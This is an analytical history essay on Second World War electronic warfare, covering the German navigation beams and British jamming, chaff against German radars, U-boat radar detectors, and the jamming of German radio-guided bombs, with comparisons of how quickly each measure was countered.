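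The two histories differ on whether the British "bent" the beams. *The Blitz* describes equipment that picked up the German signals and retransmitted them to broaden the lane. Price says the British normally transmitted unsynchronised dashes, and that any bending was accidental.

Knickebein's first combat use is hard to date. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2016) puts its introduction in February 1940 and that of the Aspirin jammer in September, seven months later. But German bombers were not yet raiding British cities in February. A beam lay across Derby on 21 June, and Jones dated serious use to the start of the night Blitz in late August. He also thought there were enough jammers by then to upset the beams and send many bombs into open country. If so, Knickebein was defeated almost as soon as heavy use began. The defeat took nearly three months if it is dated to November, when crews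 had lost confidence in the system.

Accuracy figures do not settle how well the jamming worked. *Disruption*, part of an archival study of the Coventry raid, cites a report of 8 November by Group Captain Addison, whose No. 80 Wing ran the jammers. Addison reported that analysis of the bombing had found no marked accuracy in locating targets or aiming at them, but those raids were made with jamming, and there is no comparison with raids made without it. Price also thinks Knickebein was less accurate than the British had feared, partly because the beams bent sideways as they crossed coastlines.

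### X-Gerät: bombing by stopwatch

X-Gerät used higher frequencies, between 66 and 75 megahertz, which allowed narrower beams. One beam led to the target and three others crossed it on the way. The first crossing warned the crew to get ready. At the second, the radio operator started a special clock, and at the third, the clock's hand reversed. The last two crossings were 5 kilometres apart, and the bomb release point was another 5 kilometres on, so an aircraft flying at constant speed took the same time to cover each stretch.

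At 300 kilometres an hour, for example, an aircraft took 60 seconds to fly each 5-kilometre stretch. If a headwind cut its ground speed to 250, each stretch took 72 seconds, and the clock allowed for this without anyone measuring the wind. The equipment released the bombs automatically when the hand returned to zero. A one-second error at 300 kilometres an hour would move the release point by 83 metres.

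X-Gerät needed special receivers and training, so only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it. The unit never had more than twenty aircraft available and usually flew about half that number. According to *The Blitz*, it attacked bridges in Warsaw with X-Gerät, which dates the first combat use to September 1939. Britain was a target by September 1940, and the British response is easier to time from that date.

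Jones's section learned a great deal about X-Gerät from decrypted German messages, including the angles at which stations had to set their beams. The messages gave these angles to within 5 seconds of arc, or less than 13 feet at 100 miles. Price notes that this precision impressed the British too much, because bombs fell far less accurately than engineers could point the beams.

Addison took the threat seriously. The 8 November report called X-Gerät "a stiffer problem" than Knickebein, and expressed the hope that denying it to a single unit would discourage the Germans from issuing it more widely. According to *The Blitz*, the British at first had no jammer that covered X-Gerät's frequencies. A new jammer, Bromide, sent out Morse dashes at about 100 watts, and the first few sets were in service by mid-November.

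### The wrong tone at Coventry

On the night of 14–15 November, thirteen Heinkels of Kampfgruppe 100 dropped incendiary bombs on Coventry to guide the main force. *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, from the British official history of air defence, reports that 449 bombers reached the city and that 554 people were believed killed. A Bromide jammer on the approach route had no effect.

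The British jamming signal was probably on the correct radio frequency, but British listeners had measured the audible tone carried by each beam as 1,500 hertz when it was really 2,000. They did not expect such a small difference to matter to an operator in a noisy aircraft. However, the X-Gerät receiver had a filter that accepted only tones close to 2,000 hertz, so it removed the British dashes.

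According to the notes to Jones's lecture, the Heinkel whose receiver exposed the mistake crashed in late November. Later accounts identify it as an aircraft that came down on the Dorset coast near Bridport on 6 November, eight days before the Coventry raid. If they are right, the British already had the receiver at the time of the raid, but it was waterlogged and they had not yet fully examined it.

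The British had also received several warnings of the raid. The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”* (1940), an Air Ministry note, records that a prisoner told a room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham at the full moon. *Introduction*, from the same archival study as *Disruption*, describes a decrypted message telling beam stations to prepare for three new targets. The Air Ministry identified these from the bearings as Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. *Conclusions*, another part of the study, explains that numbers on a captured map pointed the RAF elsewhere. Officers had little reason to trust one talkative prisoner over a document. By 3 p.m. on the day of the raid, about five hours before the first bombers arrived, monitors had found the beams crossing over Coventry. The defenders knew the target by then but still had no working jammer.

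Historians broadly accept that the tone was wrong. *Introduction* also reports that nothing in the files its author consulted contradicts any significant detail of Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War*. Blaming the tone for Coventry's destruction is much harder to justify. The official history says the beams were scarcely needed because bright moonlight showed the city's main features. Addison thought at the time that the night had been too clear for radio countermeasures to help much. Price adds that Coventry had many old timbered buildings and weak gun defences, and that main-force crews doubted they had needed the pathfinders at all.

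### Did the corrected jammers work?

According to Jones, the British finally countered X-Gerät in January 1941. Price believed something similar until he attended a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100, where none of half a dozen former radio operators could remember British Morse dashes. Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams, explained that the Germans switched on false beams early to attract the jammers, and usually switched on the real ones only a few minutes before the bombers reached the target. Price then went through the unit's raid reports and found effective jamming on four occasions: one in December 1940, one in March 1941 and two in May.

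German bombers made 31 major raids between mid-November and late February, and 61 attacks with more than fifty aircraft from then until 12 May. Kampfgruppe 100 did not lead all of them, but four reports of jamming is still few. The true figure could be higher, because crews might have mistaken some jamming for faulty equipment. But reports written at the time are better evidence than either side's later memories, and they make a general defeat of the beams in January unlikely.

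Langerfeld's explanation cannot cover the whole winter, because the British heard the real beams over Coventry hours before that raid. *The Blitz* gives a better chronology. During the early months of 1941, the Germans stopped setting up their beams on the afternoon before an attack, except sometimes to mislead, and waited until their aircraft were crossing the British coast. This counter-countermeasure needed no new equipment. *The Blitz* reports that it made the system harder to jam but also less efficient.

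Jones gave the only before-and-after measure of accuracy in a 1986 lecture, printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 41* (2008). It concerns the Baedeker raids of spring 1942, a series of attacks on historic English towns. The Germans had changed the tone that their X-beam receivers needed. The British knew this beforehand and had prepared "supersonic" jamming, which used a tone too high to hear, but did not use it for the first fortnight. Once they did, the proportion of German bombs on target fell from about 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

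The drop of almost three-quarters is large, and its timing supports Jones's explanation. But the two percentages come from raids on different nights, and they do not separate the effect of jamming from those of weather or other defences. Jones was also arguing against an official history that recorded only that "almost everything went wrong for the attackers" after 4 May.

### Y-Gerät: measuring distance by echo

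Y-Gerät needed only one beam. A ground station sent a signal to the bomber, and equipment on board sent it back. If the round trip took a time *t*, including a fixed delay *s* in the aircraft's equipment, the bomber's distance from the station was *c*(*t* − *s*)/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A controller on the ground followed the bomber's progress and told the crew when to drop their bombs.

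Jones had seen the method described in the Oslo report, an anonymous letter about German weapons that reached the British in November 1939. The report covered the measurement of distance but did not mention beams. Jones guessed the rest from the new device's name, which decrypts gave as Wotan. A specialist in German at the Bletchley Park codebreaking centre pointed out that Wotan was a one-eyed god, and Jones concluded that the system used a single beam. He was right, but his reasoning was unsound because the Germans had also given the name Wotan to X-Gerät, which used several beams.

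The British countermeasure, Domino, picked up the aircraft's reply and retransmitted it, so the German station received a mixture of true and false signals. An apparent extra delay of only 10 millionths of a second would add 1.5 kilometres to the measured distance, and the controller would order the bombs dropped 1.5 kilometres too early. By luck, the Germans had chosen a frequency close to that of the BBC's powerful television transmitter at Alexandra Palace in north London, which had been out of use since the war began.

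Domino was ready when the Germans began to rely on Y-Gerät early in 1941. Jones claimed that they found it jammed on the first occasion, but his memoir describes a more gradual process. The British started jamming at low power and raised it over several nights, while German aircrews and ground stations blamed each other's equipment. By that account, interference began at once but the Germans took longer to recognise it. The official history says only that the British could counter the system "with some chance of success" if they received its signals strongly enough. Price's interviews did not cover Y-Gerät. It is therefore plausible that the British defeated Y-Gerät almost as soon as the Germans came to rely on it, but the evidence is mainly Jones's word.

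### Did each defeat come faster?

| | Knickebein | X-Gerät | Y-Gerät |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use against Britain | By 21 June 1940; heavy use from late August | By September 1940 | Early 1941 |
| Correct explanation | 21 June 1940 | Autumn 1940, except for the tone; tone corrected after Coventry | Before first use |
| First countermeasure | By September 1940 | Mid-November 1940 | At first use |
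| Effective countermeasure | Late August to November 1940 | January 1941 (Jones); only on occasional nights (Price) | At or soon after first use (Jones) |
| Owner's repair | None; crews stopped relying on it | Later switch-on, early 1941; new tone by spring 1942 | None known |
| Time to defeat | Up to 3 months from heavy use | About 4 months, or no lasting defeat before 1942 | Close to zero |

Even on Jones's dates, X-Gerät lasted longer than Knickebein did after heavy use began. Counting Knickebein's time from 21 June instead would make the two roughly equal. Only Y-Gerät, which the British understood in advance, was clearly defeated faster.

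The British organisation improved throughout this period. There was no jamming unit when the Anson took off in June 1940, but two months later No. 80 Wing was ready for operations, and it soon had 180 people. The unit that flew the search aircraft received three Whitley bombers in July and, as *Wednesday 13 November* records, became a full squadron in December. Jones also had a reputation by 1941. Churchill had to intervene to save the first search flight, but after Knickebein proved real, the British could act more easily on the same kind of evidence.

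The British did not defeat X-Gerät faster than Knickebein, even though their organisation had more experience by then, because X-Gerät was harder to jam. Knickebein used known frequencies and a receiver that the British had already examined, and converted hospital equipment could interfere with it. X-Gerät required a new jammer, and its filter made the jamming fail if the tone was wrong. Y-Gerät was more sophisticated but easier to disturb, because it depended on a reply from the aircraft that the British could also receive, and they already had a powerful transmitter on the right frequency. The organisation's experience and this weakness both contributed to Y-Gerät's quick defeat, but one case cannot show how much each contributed.

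Failures to share information also slowed the organisation down. *Conclusions* reports that Jones never saw Felkin's account of what the talkative prisoner had said. Two days after the Coventry raid, Bletchley Park complained that the RAF was withholding its measurements of the beams' frequencies, bearings and operating times, which would have helped to break the beam stations' cipher. The head of the listening service apparently feared that outside information would contaminate the decrypts.

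## Radar: chaff, new wavelengths and wrong diagnoses

An opponent can intercept a radar's pulses from beyond the radar's own range, and can imitate the faint echo the radar depends on. Britain used strips of foil to imitate the echo and confuse the radars defending Germany. Germany intercepted the pulses to warn its submarines of approaching aircraft. Each side then moved its radars to a new wavelength, and the other had to work out why its countermeasure had stopped helping.

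### Why a strip of foil looks like a bomber

A radio wave passing a metal strip pushes electrons back and forth along it. If the strip is about half a wavelength long, the current reflecting from its ends stays in step with the wave and builds up. The strip then sends out a strong signal, some of which returns to the radar.

The Würzburg, which aimed German anti-aircraft guns and guided night fighters, worked at about 560 megahertz, a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres. The best strip is half that length, or 26.8 centimetres, and the British cut theirs to about 27 centimetres by 2.

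Engineers express the strength of a radar echo as an area. A strip half a wavelength long, tumbling at random, has an average echo area of about 0.15 times the wavelength squared. At the Würzburg's frequency that is 0.043 square metres, eight times the strip's real area. If 2,000 strips spread out well, their combined echo area is about 86 square metres, roughly what a heavy bomber might have. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an official American account, says that several thousand strips, weighing less than 2 ounces in total, gave the echo of one bomber. The wider British strips of 1943 were much heavier, at nearly 2 pounds for 2,000.

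The same chaff worked against the Lichtenstein, the radar that German night fighters carried. The Lichtenstein operated at about 490 megahertz, for which the ideal strip is 30.6 centimetres long, and a strip 2 centimetres wide responds over a fairly broad band. The chaff had little effect on the Freya, a long-range warning radar with a wavelength of about 2.4 metres.

Germany had made itself easier to attack by building so much of its defence around neighbouring frequencies. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, the Germans expected a short war, chose a few types of radar early and almost stopped research for two years after the fall of France.

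### What the Bruneval raid supplied

British aircraft had picked up transmissions near the Würzburg's frequency in 1941, and photographs showed one of the radars on a clifftop at Bruneval, on the French coast north of Le Havre. On the night of 27–28 February 1942, 120 British paratroops under Major John Frost landed nearby. Flight Sergeant Charles Cox, an RAF radar mechanic, took the set apart under fire. The raiders left by sea with most of its electronics, a piece of the aerial and a captured radar operator.

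British scientists learned from the parts how far an operator could retune the set, and that it had no special protection against jamming. Early Würzburgs worked between about 553 and 566 megahertz. The ideal length of a chaff strip shortens only from 27.1 to 26.5 centimetres across that range, so German operators could not escape chaff by retuning.

R. V. Jones had suggested chaff in 1937, and British scientists were already preparing trials when the paratroops landed at Bruneval. The raid gave the British confidence that a single length of strip would work against every Würzburg then in service.

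### Fifteen months on the shelf

The trials succeeded, and by the spring of 1942 Bomber Command was preparing to use chaff. Fighter Command and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, persuaded the Air Staff to wait. Britain's own night defences depended on radar, and further trials that year showed that chaff could blind it. The Germans would also find strips on the ground after the first raid and could easily measure them.

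*103 Squadron RAF*, a squadron history, notes that the Germans had developed a similar system called Düppel but had not used it. German commanders too feared retaliation, and kept the subject so secret that engineers did little work on a countermeasure.

By the summer of 1943 Germany had few bombers left in the west, and Britain was getting night-fighter radars that coped better with chaff. The chiefs of staff waited until the Allies had landed in Sicily on 10 July, because they did not want German aircraft using chaff against the invasion. Churchill then approved using chaff over Germany, about fifteen months after it was ready.

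The losses caused by delaying the use of chaff are hard to estimate. Between 5 March and 24 July 1943, in attacks mainly on the Ruhr, Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft in 18,506 sorties, or 4.7 per cent. In the four Hamburg raids that followed, when it used chaff, it lost 2.8 per cent. At that rate, it would have lost about 350 fewer bombers in the earlier raids. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the Germans would not have adapted for four and a half months, and they adapted in about one. The feared retaliation came in October 1943, when German aircraft dropped their own chaff, Düppel, over England, but the Germans had too few bombers to do much harm.

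### Hamburg and after

German night fighters worked in fixed zones. In each zone, one Würzburg radar tracked a bomber and another tracked a fighter, while a controller on the ground directed the fighter pilot towards the bomber until the fighter's own Lichtenstein radar picked it up. Chaff disrupted every step. On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British crews on their way to Hamburg dropped about 92 million strips, weighing 40 tons. Controllers could not tell which echoes were bombers, and gunners whose radar had failed fired blindly.

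| Target and date | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the Ruhr, 5 March–24 July 1943 | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Essen, 25–26 July | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| Hamburg, 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August | 596 | 40 | 6.7% |
| Berlin, 23–24 August | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |
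| Mainly Berlin, 18 November 1943–31 March 1944 | 20,224 | 1,047 | 5.2% |

At the earlier loss rate, the bomber force would have lost about 37 aircraft on the first Hamburg raid instead of 12. That difference is very unlikely to be luck, but Hamburg is close to the sea, so crews spent less time over defended country than on raids to the Ruhr. Essen, a Ruhr city, is a fairer comparison. The force lost 26 aircraft there, compared with 33 expected at the earlier rate, and that difference could easily be chance. The first Hamburg raid therefore shows that chaff worked, but overstates how many bombers it would save on an ordinary target.

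Losses over Hamburg rose with each raid, although a violent thunderstorm brought down some of the aircraft lost on 2–3 August. Storms do not explain the higher losses over Berlin later that month. The attackers lost 47 of 1,027 aircraft (4.6 per cent) in three raids on Berlin in March, without chaff, and 125 of 1,665 (7.5 per cent) in three raids between 23 August and 4 September, with chaff.

Chaff lost its main advantage in the second half of August 1943, about four weeks after its first use, because the Germans had found a way to shoot down bombers that did not depend on the radars it confused. Bomber crews still had good reason to drop it, since radar-aimed guns remained much less accurate and the old system of fixed zones never recovered. Losses would presumably have been worse without it.

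### How Germany repaired its defences

The Germans did this mostly by changing how they controlled their fighters. Major Hajo Herrmann had already been training pilots of single-engined day fighters to attack bombers over the target, where searchlights and fires lit them up. The method, Wild Boar, needed no radar in the aircraft. Herrmann's pilots had tried it over Cologne on 3–4 July, three weeks before the first chaff fell, so the Germans only had to expand it. Losses were high in bad weather, when pilots without proper night equipment crashed trying to land.

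Tame Boar, which followed, sent twin-engined night fighters into the bomber stream to find their own targets. Controllers stopped tracking single aircraft and broadcast a running commentary on the whole stream's position, height and heading. Chaff did little to hinder this and sometimes helped, because a long cloud of it showed roughly where the bombers were. The Freya radars could also still detect aircraft despite the short strips.

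German engineers also modified the Würzburg. One attachment, Würzlaus, used the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when a wave bounces off something moving. The change equals twice the target's speed towards the radar divided by the wavelength. A bomber approaching at 90 metres a second shifts the Würzburg's signal by about 336 hertz, while chaff drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second shifts it by only 37. The operator could use this difference to pick out the aircraft, though less well in a strong wind. Another attachment, Nürnberg, let the operator listen for the flutter that propellers added to an echo. A third, Wismar, let the radar change frequency over a much wider band. These changes helped, but skilled crews still had to work harder than before Hamburg and got poorer results.

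### SN-2 and the aircraft that landed at Woodbridge

The fighters themselves needed a radar that chaff did not affect. The Lichtenstein SN-2 worked at about 90 megahertz, a wavelength of 3.3 metres, so the ideal chaff strip would be 1.67 metres long. A 27-centimetre strip was a sixth of that length and returned almost no echo. The radar's aerial, a set of large rods on the nose, slowed the aircraft. SN-2 reached a few units in the autumn of 1943 and was common by early 1944. It helped German crews inflict Bomber Command's worst loss of the war on 30–31 March, when 95 of 795 aircraft failed to return from a raid on Nuremberg.

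The British were slow to find the German SN-2 radar. They had begun operations with Serrate, a receiver that let their night fighters home on German night fighters' radar transmissions, on 30 June 1943, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1943*. Serrate covered only the frequencies of the older Lichtenstein radar. As German units changed to SN-2, it picked up fewer and fewer signals, although night fighters were still shooting down bombers. British intelligence had come across the name SN-2 by early 1944 but did not know the radar's frequency, and its transmissions were hard to tell from those of German ground radars on similar wavelengths.

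Early on 13 July 1944 a Junkers 88 night fighter landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk. Its crew had flown the wrong way on their compass and believed they were over friendly territory. The aircraft carried a working SN-2 radar and Flensburg, a receiver that homed on Monica. Monica was the radar that warned British bombers of fighters behind them. Trials with the captured aircraft showed that Flensburg could follow a bomber from many miles away, and Bomber Command removed Monica.

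About ten days after the landing, British bombers were dropping chaff strips long enough to confuse SN-2. The RAF already had stocks of long foil, which it had ordered for use against German coastal radars during the Normandy invasion, so it mostly just had to distribute them.

It is less clear how quickly the long chaff reduced losses. Only 4 of 629 aircraft failed to return from Kiel on 23–24 July, but 61 of 801 were lost in raids on Stuttgart and Hamburg on 28–29 July, under a bright moon. Losses then fell through the autumn, but by then Germany was also running out of aviation fuel and had lost its warning radars in France, so chaff cannot be the only reason. Late July 1944 is the earliest reasonable date for the defeat of SN-2, nine or ten months after it entered service.

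The Allies were behind in the jamming war for most of the winter of 1943–44, although the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy claimed that they were always a step ahead.

### Metox against the first airborne radar

At sea, Germany was the side trying to understand an enemy radar. A U-boat had to spend hours on the surface charging its batteries, usually at night. From early 1941 British aircraft hunted U-boats with ASV Mark II, a radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. In June 1942 the aircraft also began using a powerful searchlight, which the crew switched on in the last moments of an attack.

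The Germans found the cause without much trouble. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking section, reports that the Germans captured an ASV Mark II in the spring of 1942 and tested a receiver that summer. Such a receiver has an advantage over the radar it detects. The pulse reaching the U-boat weakens with the square of the distance, but the echo also weakens on its way back, so it falls with the fourth power. Doubling the distance cuts the signal at the U-boat to a quarter and the echo at the aircraft to a sixteenth.

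The French firm Metox made the receiver, the R600. U-107 sailed from Lorient with one on 15 August 1942. In its first five days the boat picked up radar six times, dived each time and escaped attack. The set was fragile and could not show which direction a signal came from. OP-20-G puts its effective range at about 6 miles. That was still enough warning, because an aircraft at 150 miles an hour needs almost two and a half minutes to cover that distance, and a U-boat could dive in well under a minute.

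The metre-wave radar therefore lasted about a year and a half before it was countered, or only two to three months counting from the introduction of the searchlight, which made it a serious threat at night. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the U-boat command's diary, records that Allied air patrols achieved little between November 1942 and January 1943.

### Silence in the headphones

Britain responded with a 10-centimetre radar, ASV Mark III, which entered service in February and March 1943. Metox could not receive wavelengths below 60 centimetres, so aircraft again arrived without warning. By 23 March, U-boat command had recorded in its diary the loss of 14 boats to air attack in and around the Bay of Biscay since the previous July, five of them since the start of February. Losses had risen from about 1.3 a month to 3. The diary's writer did not know whether to blame better detection equipment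 or better aircraft.

One commander, Werner Hartenstein of U-156, guessed correctly almost at once. On 7 March he reported a new kind of radar against which Metox was useless, and an American aircraft sank his boat the next day. But most crews treated a silent receiver as proof that no radar was present. On 30 May the commander of U-196 reported that aircraft "without radar" had flown at the boat twice in the dark, and U-667 sent a similar report in September. Headquarters was trying to find the cause from reports like these, in which crews had already ruled out radar.

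Over the next six months the Germans acted on several explanations, sometimes on more than one at a time.

| Suspected cause | Main period | German response | Evidence that seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar pulses that made no audible sound in the headphones | March–May 1943 | A visual indicator, the "Magic Eye", added to Metox | It detected some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean |
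| Infra-red detectors | Summer 1943 | Special paint and experimental detectors | Crews had seen a dull red glow on attacking aircraft |
| Radar transmissions too short to notice | Summer 1943 | The Hagenuk receiver, which searched automatically | It would explain why operators heard nothing |
| Radio waves given off by Metox itself | August–November 1943 | A ban on Metox, then on the first Hagenuk model | Tests showed that Metox radiated strongly |

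The Magic Eye succeeded by accident, because naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were then using an inaudible signal on a wavelength Metox could receive. According to OP-20-G, German technicians seem to have believed for a couple of months that they had solved the problem.

The radiation theory did the most damage. Germany lost 34 U-boats in July 1943, 13 of them in the Bay of Biscay. On 5 August, according to *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the command stopped all boats from sailing until they had the new Hagenuk set. An order of 13 August, reproduced in *Enclosure to the Kriegstagebuch of "U-230"*, banned Metox in all sea areas and required commanders to remove an essential part of the set and lock it away. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *War Diary of the German Naval Staff* (1948) records that on 1 September the naval staff still thought Metox's radiation had in all probability played a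 fatal part in the collapse of the submarine campaign since May.

OP-20-G treats this theory as contrary to common sense, which is unfair. Metox did radiate, and the Allies had studied whether aircraft could home on it before giving up the idea as impractical. But the theory was difficult to disprove by acting on it, because keeping boats in port would reduce losses whatever had caused them.

### The radar Germany already had

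British bombers first used H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground below, on 30–31 January 1943. Three nights later a Stirling carrying one crashed near Rotterdam, giving Germany a 10-centimetre radar. ASV Mark III was closely related to H2S but adapted for finding submarines.

German engineers understood the importance of the find. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) describes a committee with far-reaching powers that was set up within two weeks and first met on 22 February. Bombs destroyed the captured set at the Telefunken works in Berlin on the night of 1–2 March. But a Halifax with an almost intact H2S crashed in Holland the same night, so the research could resume immediately, according to *The 466 Sqdn left from Leconfield at 1943-03-02 at 19:08*, a record of the raid.

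The navy knew too. *Horchtag*, a study of German radar reconnaissance over the Bay of Biscay, quotes a late February report by the head of naval ordnance. He warned that a captured British set worked on 5.7 centimetres and that German receivers picked up nothing below 20. He had the wavelength wrong but was right that the receivers could not detect the set. Admiral Dönitz, the navy's commander, suspected that such a radar might explain two recent losses in Biscay and ordered urgent work on a defence.

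This suggests that the navy's leaders had the correct explanation before most U-boats had met the new radar but did not stick with it, whereas the usual account is that the navy had no idea what was happening. OP-20-G wrote that the Germans were completely unaware of the cause for months, but its history relied on intercepted radio messages, which would not show what Dönitz heard in conference.

Part of the reason was that they could not easily test it. Germany had closed its centimetre-wave laboratories at the end of November 1942, partly because specialists thought that targets would reflect too little of such short waves back to the radar. The air ministry declared the decision final on 15 January 1943, less than three weeks before the Stirling crashed. A 10-centimetre receiver had to come from an industry that had just abandoned centimetre-wave work. The navy could install a Magic Eye,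 paint the boats or order crews to switch off Metox much sooner, so it tried those first.

The U-boats also faced several new dangers at once. Besides radar, the August diary lists escort-carrier aircraft and cooperation between aircraft and warships as causes of their difficulties, and it records suspicions of sabotage. From the summer, German aircraft flew long night patrols over Biscay, apparently to search for Allied radar signals, but did not settle the matter.

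By September 1943, the U-boat command had accepted that the Allies were using centimetre radar. OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking unit, could not say how the command found out. The Germans responded with Naxos, a receiver for wavelengths between 3 and 12 centimetres. In November, U-537 reported that Naxos had picked up signals "typical" of the Rotterdam set, an Allied centimetre radar, and that an aircraft had attacked on a day when Naxos was out of order (*Excerpt of the Radio Log "U.-537"*).

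The Germans still lacked a good receiver after they had identified the cause. The first Naxos aerial was so insensitive that its warnings came almost too late to use. Its porcelain rods often broke, and the crew had to carry it up on deck after surfacing and take it down before diving. The commander of U-625 was lost at sea in January 1944 when the aerial could not be cleared in time for a crash dive. A better aerial, Fliege, arrived in early February and made Naxos an effective warning device.

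| Radar | First use | Correct explanation | Effective countermeasure | Time to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Würzburg | 1940 | By spring 1942 | Chaff, 24 July 1943 | About 3 years, including 15 months' withholding |
| SN-2 | Autumn 1943 | July 1944 | Long chaff, late July 1944 at the earliest | 9–10 months |
| ASV Mark II | Early 1941 | Spring 1942 | Metox, August–September 1942 | About 18 months |
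| ASV Mark III | February–March 1943 | Suspected in February 1943, accepted by September | Naxos with Fliege, February 1944 | 11–12 months |

ASV Mark III lasted eleven or twelve months before the Germans countered it. They spent about six of those months on wrong diagnoses and another five making Naxos work. By then the Allies were moving to a wavelength of 3 centimetres. This time the Germans learned of the change from a crashed aircraft, and they had the Mücke aerial at sea to detect it in May 1944. They also sent out two U-boats, U-406 in February and U-473 in April, with equipment to investigate every type of Allied radar, but the Allies sank both.

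On 13 November 1943, according to *November 1943*, the U-boat command assured its boats that Naxos and two other sets would cover every important radar wavelength, but admitted that the enemy seemed to be locating their patrol lines by methods it still could not detect. One of those methods was reading the command's radio messages, which no receiver could reveal.

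## Guided bombs, homing torpedoes and missile seekers

A guided weapon corrects its course after launch, so it depends on a signal that an opponent may be able to drown out or imitate. The German guided bombs of 1943 received steering commands by radio from the aircraft that dropped them. Other weapons carried a seeker, which sensed the target's propeller noise, radar echo or engine heat and steered towards it. Opponents took between a few weeks and six years to find an effective countermeasure.

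### Steering a bomb by radio

Germany used two radio-guided bombs against ships. The larger, Fritz X, weighed over 3,000 pounds and could pierce more than 5 inches of armour, according to *Fritz X*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018). The Hs 293 had small wings and a rocket, and was suited to attacking merchant ships and escorts. Both used the same radio control equipment. A crewman in the bomber watched a flare or light in the bomb's tail and moved a joystick to keep it lined up with the ship.

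C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine, explained the command link just after the war. The transmitter alternated between tones of 1,000 and 1,500 hertz about ten times a second, and the joystick changed how long each tone lasted. If one tone took up a fraction *f* of each cycle, the turn command was in effect 2*f* − 1. The bomb flew straight when the two tones had equal shares, while a share of 75 per cent gave half the maximum turn command to one side. A second pair of tones, at 8,000 and 12,000 hertz, controlled climb and descent.

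The transmitter could send these tones on any of twenty channels between 48.1 and 50 megahertz, so several bombers could each steer their own bomb. The crew could change the channel, but the tones and the 2-megahertz band were fixed.

### Jamming the wrong frequencies

The Allies knew such a weapon was coming. From 1941, British intelligence had received reports of a remotely controlled bomb, and decrypted messages gave further warning in mid-1943. But neither the reports nor the messages revealed its control frequency.

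Many accounts date the first use of German guided bombs to 25 August 1943, when Hs 293s attacked escorts in the Bay of Biscay. Cox dates it to July, when German aircraft dropped guided bombs on Sicilian ports with little success and the Allies did not realise the bombs were being steered. On 9 September, Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, which was on its way to surrender to the Allies, and killed 1,393 men. More Fritz X bombs then damaged several warships supporting the Allied landings at Salerno.

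Prisoners' reports suggested that the control signals were near 20 megahertz. The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington built jammers for 10 to 35 megahertz, but they had no effect because the bombs' receivers were tuned to 48 megahertz or above. C.I.C. reported that this first effort seemed to improve morale without affecting the bombs' accuracy. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, a rumour spread that electric razors jammed the bombs, and many sailors bought them.

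The Navy gave two destroyer escorts, *Frederick C. Davis* and *Herbert C. Jones*, search receivers that covered 15 kilohertz to 3,000 megahertz, so that it would not have to rely on its guess. The ships reported for duty on 15 October and escorted convoys along the Algerian coast, where attacks were frequent. During an attack on 6 November, they picked up signals between 48 and 50 megahertz just as lookouts saw bombs being launched.

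By the next big attack, on 26 November, both ships had rebuilt their jammers for the correct band. *Jones* delayed jamming one signal long enough to record it so that the laboratory could copy the tones, but a bomb remained under control during the recording. In the same attack, an Hs 293 sank the troopship *Rohna* and killed 1,045 American servicemen. The Navy later assigned a minesweeper, *Sustain*, to listen for signals so that the other ships could concentrate on jamming.

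### What the recovered bombs added

At the end of September, two Hs 293s failed to explode during a raid on Ajaccio in Corsica, and the Allies recovered parts from the shallow harbour. They captured more parts as they overran airfields in Italy. The two escorts still had the wrong jammers five weeks after the raid, so the Allies seem to have corrected the frequency by listening to transmissions before they could do so from the wreckage.

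The hardware mattered more for the next generation of jammers. It showed that the bomb's aerial favoured signals from the bomber above and sharply reduced those from ships below. A jammer therefore needed a lot of power, and also had to match the channel and one of the tones closely. Bombs usually flew for less than a minute. Operators trained to find and jam a signal within 15 seconds, which still left the German crewman in control for at least a quarter of the flight.

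British engineers found a way to jam the bomb without first finding its channel. Like most radios of the time, the bomb's receiver converted whatever channel it was tuned to into one lower frequency, 3 megahertz, before extracting the tones. The British transmitted at 47 and 50 megahertz together. Inside the receiver, the two signals mixed to produce their difference, 3 megahertz, which interfered with the command on every channel. The Germans could not prevent this by switching channels between attacks, because the 3-megahertz stage could not be changed without rebuilding the receivers.

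The Americans distrusted this method because it would fail completely if intelligence had the 3-megahertz figure wrong. They developed a jammer that detected the control signal, tuned itself to match and sent false commands that steered the bomb into the sea.

### Jamming or fighters?

C.I.C. estimates that nearly half the bombs launched around Salerno hit or did damage by a near miss, and credits jamming with sharply reducing that percentage at Anzio, where the Allies landed in January 1944. Martin Bollinger, whose book *Warriors and Wizards* (2010) is a detailed study of the campaign, reached a different conclusion. Isegoria's *The Nazi Smart Bombs* (2014), a blog post reproducing a magazine article, gives his totals of 903 sorties by German aircraft carrying about 1,200 guided weapons.

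| What happened to the weapon | Number | Share of those carried |
|---|---|---|
| The bomber never launched it | About 500 | 42% |
| Launched, but the guidance did not work | About 230 | 19% |
| Responded to guidance but missed | About 420 | 35% |
| Hit, or did damage by a near miss | At most 51 | 4% |

The article describes the unlaunched weapons as almost a third of the total, but Bollinger's own ratios imply that about 700 of the 1,200 were launched. At most one in 14 of those launched did any damage, and one in nine of those that responded to their operators. German crews had achieved about 50 per cent in operational testing.

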